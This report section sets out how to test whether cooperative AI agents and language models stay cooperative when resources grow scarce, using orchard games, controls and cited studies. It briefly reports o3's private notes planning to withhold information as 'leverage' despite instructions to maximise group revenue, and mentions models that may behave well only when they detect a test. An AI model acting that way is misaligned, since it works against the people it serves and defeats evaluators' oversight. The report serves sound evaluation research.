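Institutions can keep selfish agents cooperating for as long as the payments or penalties last. To test whether agents would spare each other without these incentives, researchers need to take agents that cooperated when resources were abundant, reduce the supply, and compare their behavior with that of selfish agents that went through the same change. Different research groups have tried most parts of this test, but apparently none has combined them all.

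### Training and testing at every supply level

The test could use an orchard like the one in Gathering, where agents can pick apples or attack each other. Researchers would choose several levels of apple supply, train separate groups of agents at each, and test every group at every level.

| | Tested in plenty | Tested in mild scarcity | Tested in severe scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained in plenty** | Familiar conditions | Small cut | Large cut |
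| **Trained in mild scarcity** | Supply rises | Familiar conditions | Small cut |
| **Trained in severe scarcity** | Large rise | Supply rises | Familiar conditions |

The attack rates from Gathering fill only the diagonal of this grid, because each group stayed at the level where it had trained. The top row matters most here because it covers agents trained under abundance. The bottom row would show whether agents that learned to fight in a shortage stop when there is enough for everyone.

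At each level of abundance, half the groups are selfish, and the other half receive a reward that also counts some of their neighbours' apples. The selfish agents trained in abundance are the essential control. Any agents trained with plentiful apples might stay peaceful after the supply is cut because they never learned to aim, and without the control, a researcher could credit this to the cooperative training.

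Even in the rich orchard, agents need to sometimes face situations where few apples are in view and attacking would bring a selfish agent more reward. Without such situations, both rewards favour the same behaviour, and training may produce no difference to measure.

The 2022 study by McKee and colleagues is a good model for the training. They ran each condition ten times, using the same maps for the first run of every condition, another shared set for the second, and so on. This prevents a lucky set of maps from being mistaken for an effect of the training. With three supply levels, two kinds of reward and ten runs of each combination, the orchard test would need 60 groups and 180 tests.

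Researchers should keep partners the same when they change supply, because an agent might fire only because it was attacked. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) shows why partners and environments should be varied separately. Agents that had trained in many environments coped well when the goals in a foraging task moved, but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both changed at once, they achieved only about half as much as agents trained for both.

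The researchers should also check that the cut creates real pressure. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs in their energy simulation, one small model reduced the energy it used to decide what to do from about 74 units to 42, and it earned more per unit used. If an agent in that position stayed generous, that would be poor evidence that it is generous in hardship.

### Testing frozen agents, then letting them learn

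The first round of tests uses frozen policies, so any difference between the groups comes from their earlier training. The researchers then let the agents keep learning in the scarce orchard, rewarding each agent only for its own apples. If the neighbours' apples still counted, the agents would still be trained to cooperate, much as DRIVE's incentives continued throughout its tests.

The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results. They give attacks per 100 steps for agents trained in plenty.

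| | Plenty, frozen | Scarcity, frozen | Scarcity, after more learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained selfishly | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Trained to cooperate | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| **Gap** | **1** | **18** | **2** |

The gap of 1 under abundance is almost uninformative, because neither group has much to gain by attacking. The gap of 18 under scarcity shows that the cooperative training made a difference that wasn't visible under abundance. The training could have given the agents a habit of leaving others alone or a preference for sparing them. It could also have left them worse at aiming, so the researchers should give both groups target practice before the test.

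The agents trained to cooperate still attack 12 times as often as before. This could mean that they give modest weight (w) to others, or that they have a habit of not attacking that partly breaks down in unfamiliar surroundings. It rules out a rigid habit of never attacking.

The researchers could distinguish a preference from a habit by changing how much an attack hurts the victim without changing what the attacker gains. For example, they could give some rivals free apples while they are out of play and mark them with a different colour. An agent that cares about its rivals' losses should attack the compensated ones more readily, while an agent that holds back out of habit should treat both alike. Agents trained in an orchard where attacking rarely gained them anything would have little reason to learn what the colours meant, so this comparison works best with groups trained in mild scarcity.

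After more learning, the gap shrank from 18 points to 2. The earlier training had affected behaviour, but most of that effect disappeared under a reward that favoured attacking. This doesn't prove that the training had instilled only a habit, because further learning can also wear away a preference that exists only in the policy. The remaining 2 points could be due to chance, depending on how much the ten runs vary.

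To measure the speed of the change, the researchers could also record attacks throughout the extra training and report how many games it takes for the gap to halve. Here, if the selfish group stays at 30 attacks, the gap halves when the cooperative group reaches 21. The researchers should compare this with how long beginners take to become aggressive in the same orchard. If the cooperative agents take no longer than beginners, they may only have needed time to learn how to fight.

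Willis and colleagues measured something similar by adding users instead of removing apples. They trained a single agent in a version of the harvest game, then added others one at a time until there were seven, with 9,000 games of training at each stage. In all five runs, groups of two to four kept the orchard productive, while groups of five to seven stripped it. Adding agents left fewer apples for each, but it also reduced the share of the damage each agent did that fell on itself, from about a half with two agents to a seventh with seven. Cutting the apples while keeping the number of agents fixed would separate these two effects. The agents were also selfish throughout, so they lost restraint that had benefited them, rather than concern for others.

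### Language models need a similar control

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model trained to cooperate in one game would cooperate in a very different one without further training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on examples of cooperative reasoning from a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then put 100 copies of the trained model into a version of Sugarscape where agents needed both sugar and spice to survive, and ran a second population of 100 unmodified copies as a control. They instructed both populations to act as exploiters.

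The training carried over to a new game, even against hostile instructions. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their meetings, compared with 21.6% for the control. Among agents that died of old age or starvation, old age accounted for 85% of deaths in the trained group and 13% in the control.

However, the cooperation may have carried over as skill rather than concern for others. Half the agents used up sugar quickly and the other half used up spice quickly, so trading helped both sides, and a selfish agent that understood this would have traded too. The unmodified model was a useful control, but a better control would have been a model with the same amount of extra training on well-reasoned text about something other than cooperation. Hsing and colleagues also kept the supply conditions the same for both populations. Repeating the experiment with less sugar and spice, and counting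 how often agents broke a deal when breaking it would have saved them, would come much closer to testing whether cooperation survives scarcity.

### Restoring the supply

Once the agents have adapted to scarcity, the researchers return the supply to its old level. This step is informative for agents that have kept learning, for language models that carry notes from one round to the next, and for people. In Colombia, people did not go back to their earlier restraint when their pool recovered. A frozen agent with no memory responds only to what it sees, so it will do whatever it did before and the step adds no information.

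Suppose the cooperative agents that reached 28 attacks fall back to 1 when the apples return. They might seem to have recovered fully, but selfish agents are almost as peaceful in plenty. Only a second shortage would show whether the cooperative training still had any effect. If they instead kept attacking ten times per 100 steps in plenty, fighting would have become a habit that outlasted its usefulness. (These numbers are invented too.)

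Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, give a formula for how well a group withstands a shock such as a sudden loss of apples. They compare a disrupted run with an undisturbed one on some measure of the group's welfare:

J = (t + F × a + G × b) / (t + a + b)

Here t is the time before the shock, a is the time from the shock to the worst point, and b is the time from the worst point to the end of the recovery period. F is the group's total welfare during the decline divided by its total over the same steps in the undisturbed run, and G is the same ratio for the recovery. If the shock comes at step 200, the worst point comes at step 300, and the recovery period ends at step 500, with F = 0.6 and G = 0.8, then J is 0.84.

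The formula treats the time before the shock as perfect, so a later shock gives a better score. With 700 calm steps instead of 200 and everything else unchanged, J would be 0.92. It's safer to report F and G separately, or to introduce the shock at the same time for every group.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* applies the method to four measures: the apples available, the trees left intact, equality, and how long agents wait between apples. It combines the four scores with a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have a harmonic mean of 0.57 and an ordinary average of 0.81.

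A group's recovery score doesn't show why the group did well or badly. Even perfectly cooperative agents would eat less after losing half their apples, and selfish agents in the harvest game revived the orchard by knocking each other out of play. To interpret the score, researchers also need the number of attacks and the recovery score of the selfish control group.

### Three kinds of shortage

A cut in supply can change the incentives in at least three ways, and a fall in cooperation means something different in each case. The table uses the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report's discussion of social dilemmas. The last column gives the w an agent needs in order to cooperate with a cooperating partner.

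| Situation | R | T | P | S | w needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All payoffs halved | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Stronger temptation | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Food for only one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | No w is enough |

Halving every payoff provides a check on the other conditions, because an agent that starts defecting when this happens is reacting to something other than the incentives, such as the size of the numbers.

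An agent that cooperates in the original game but defects when the temptation is stronger behaves as if its w were between 1/3 and 2/3, unless it is following a simple rule about supply.

In the last row, two agents each need three units of food to live, but only four are left. A payoff of 1 means survival, and if both grab, each has an even chance of surviving. If they share equally, both die, so even an agent that valued the other's life as much as its own would want one of them to take the food. This is no longer a social dilemma, because sharing leaves both worse off than fighting. Harming another agent is weak evidence of selfishness here, as it was in the fishery that could feed only four of its five agents, so researchers should report such cases separately from milder shortages.

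### What Melting Pot and Concordia vary

The best-known benchmarks for cooperation between artificial agents vary the agents' partners more than the supply of resources. Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, separates the physical world of a game from the other agents in it. Researchers can train their agents in that world for as long as they like, then test them with unfamiliar partners and no further learning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes over 50 such worlds and more than 250 test scenarios, and states that the benchmark mainly tests adaptation to new social situations, not new physical ones.

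Some scenarios mix a majority of tested agents with a few strangers, and others reverse the proportions. The original version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), also fills a game with copies of a single agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own. If an orchard test introduced new partners along with the shortage, cooperative training could therefore look fragile because of the partners rather than the shortage.

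Melting Pot includes several versions of the harvest game that differ in how easily an agent can exclude others. In one, the apples are in rooms that a single agent can defend. The standard tests don't train agents at one level of supply and test them at another, although Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues adapted the harvest game to study disruptions.

The main score is also a poor measure of concern for others, because it averages the rewards of the tested agents but not their partners. An agent could raise it by robbing its partners. Reporting the partners' rewards as a secondary measure, as Agapiou and colleagues suggest, would help.

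A high average score on the benchmark can hide weak cooperative abilities, just as peace under abundance can, because much of the score may come from situations that don't require cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed how entries from 23 teams in a contest using the benchmark performed on 51 unseen scenarios. The top entries tended to earn high scores where cooperative abilities weren't needed, while some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner reportedly used hand-written rules for particular games.

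Concordia does something similar for language models, with situations described in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2024 contest, in which agents haggled over fruit, organised a strike or negotiated an alliance between villages. All the entries ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it. The final tests used 14 unseen scenarios and unfamiliar partners, and changed the time, place and number of players.

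The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents did worse in scenarios that required persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams reported much better results on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice set. The scores are weak evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026, but the drop on unfamiliar scenarios is a good reason to keep some test conditions secret.

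Smith and colleagues don't describe varying supply either. They designed most Concordia scenarios so that an agent does well only by finding deals that benefit both sides. But a scarcity test has to include cases where sparing someone leaves the agent worse off.

### Controlling for the size of the payoffs

A shortage usually makes the numbers in a language model's instructions smaller, and this alone may change how the model behaves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed even though the incentives stayed the same. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

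| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Most of the change in cooperation occurred at the small scales, where the payoffs were fractions. Grok mostly defected at those scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the payoffs grew. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative".

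Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They told models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own and had them play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or by 10 did not qualitatively change how any of the five models played.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues found the biggest effects when the numbers were very small, but Kundu and colleagues only tested making the numbers larger. Kundu and colleagues also told the models to maximise their points and had them reason before answering, whereas Han and colleagues used a story about a criminal interrogation and assigned each model a personality. Finally, Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples per decision, so they could easily have missed a shift as small as Claude's eight percentage points.

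A scarcity test for language models should therefore include a version with smaller numbers but the same incentives, and it should avoid fractions. It should also include a change that ought to affect the models' behavior. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit that a cooperator gives its partner, several models started cooperating at much lower levels of similarity, so those models did respond to the incentives.

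### Controlling for competence

An agent may fail to help because it doesn't know how. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed an experiment to separate inability from unwillingness. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete their own tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept its copy, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

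The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, the models only had to answer them and submit finished work, so a poor result pointed to unwillingness. When a program answered all the requests, a poor result pointed to inability. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of what a simple ideal strategy achieved.

| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
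|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but didn't share, while GPT-4.1 mini struggled with both. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, which suggests that it was already able to share.

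This method may mistake a lack of competence for an unwillingness to share. Without automation, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests and completed half the possible tasks, but its output fell to 17% when a program made the requests. A model that was simply unwilling to share should not have answered so many requests without automation. Perhaps the automated requests were too numerous for it to handle, which would be a problem of competence.

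In a fishery or orchard, researchers could apply the same idea by testing whether an agent can work out a sustainable catch, and by giving some agents a tool that calculates it. If the agents with the tool stop overfishing, they had lacked foresight, but if they continue, unwillingness or distrust of the others becomes a better explanation. The researchers would have to repeat the test at every supply level, because planning for a lake that can barely feed everyone is harder than planning for a full one.

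### Tests, games and real stakes

A language model may also behave differently because it believes nobody can get hurt. Telling GPT-4o that it was in a simulation game may have made it attack less in the world without food, but that label changed the story as well as the stakes, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of believing that the situation is a test.

Small changes in wording can affect cooperation even when the facts stay the same. Kundu and colleagues described some partners by how different they were instead of how similar, such as "20% different" instead of "80% similar". One model, Gemma 4, had readily cooperated with partners described as mostly similar, but with the new wording it cooperated only if its partner was 0% different.

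To test whether a model is reacting to scarcity or acting out a familiar plot about starvation, researchers can describe each supply level in three ways: as a survival story, as a game with points, and as ordinary work such as sharing a computing budget. They then compare the effect of cutting supplies within each description. If attacks rise in the survival story but not in the computing task, the model may be acting out the plot. If they rise by a similar amount in all three, the shortage itself is a better explanation.

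After each run, the researchers could ask the model whether it thought the situation was real, since asking beforehand might make it suspect a test. Its answer would not be conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Telling the model that the stakes are real would not rule out suspicion either, because it can doubt the assurance.

### Looking inside a model

Reading a model's reasoning can distinguish motives that produce the same choices. In the game used by Kundu and colleagues, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting on a cooperator raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2, so an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of w relative to its own cooperates if w is above 1/2. A selfish agent may also cooperate. If it expects its partner to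 copy its choice with probability b and otherwise to defect, it gets 2b on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates if b is above 1/2.

When the researchers added 3 to what each player gets from a cooperative partner, both boundaries fell to 1/5, so the match doesn't depend on the original payoffs. A selfish agent that believes it is facing its near-copy can therefore look exactly like an agent that cares about its partner. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the models' written reasons, and found that they mostly concerned the model's own payoff and seldom the total for both players. This suggests that the cooperation would disappear with a partner that reasoned differently, which researchers can test directly.

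o3's private notes also supported Yadav and colleagues' conclusion about the model. About 39% of them contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no market and it lost nothing by sharing.

But a model can give reasons that didn't drive its choice, and training can shape those reasons directly. Hsing and colleagues selected training examples that justified cooperation by principle and left out those that relied on retaliation or purely on outcomes. A model trained on such examples will tend to give principled reasons regardless of why it cooperates.

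To learn why an agent holds back from attacking, researchers could search the network's internal activity for a signal that tracks how much a neighbour stands to lose. Finding one wouldn't show that it restrains the agent, because an exploiter also benefits from knowing what hurts its rival, so researchers would then need to suppress the signal. If the agent attacked more but was no worse at picking apples or aiming, that would be good evidence that it had been holding back because of what its neighbour would lose. Repeating the measurement during the extra training in scarcity could show whether the signal fades or remains while the agent stops acting on it.

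### What a finite set of tests can't rule out

Different rules can produce the same results in every condition researchers try, no matter how many they try. An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat behave identically with a partner that never defects. Han and colleagues warn that even ten rounds of play can't establish which strategy a model is following. An agent that is peaceful at three supply levels may attack at a fourth, or when it has five rivals instead of one.

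Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If an agent never attacks in 300 independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its attack rate is still about 1%. At that rate, it would attack about 10,000 times in a million similar situations. The calculation assumes that later situations resemble the trials, so it doesn't cover a new kind of shortage or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

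Researchers can reduce these risks by searching for conditions that make an agent attack, instead of testing only the ones they thought of. They can start with a case where the agent nearly attacked, then vary the supply, the temptation and the partners. Agents that keep learning after deployment would need to be retested periodically, under both scarcity and abundance, because they could lose a cooperative disposition long before a shortage revealed the loss.
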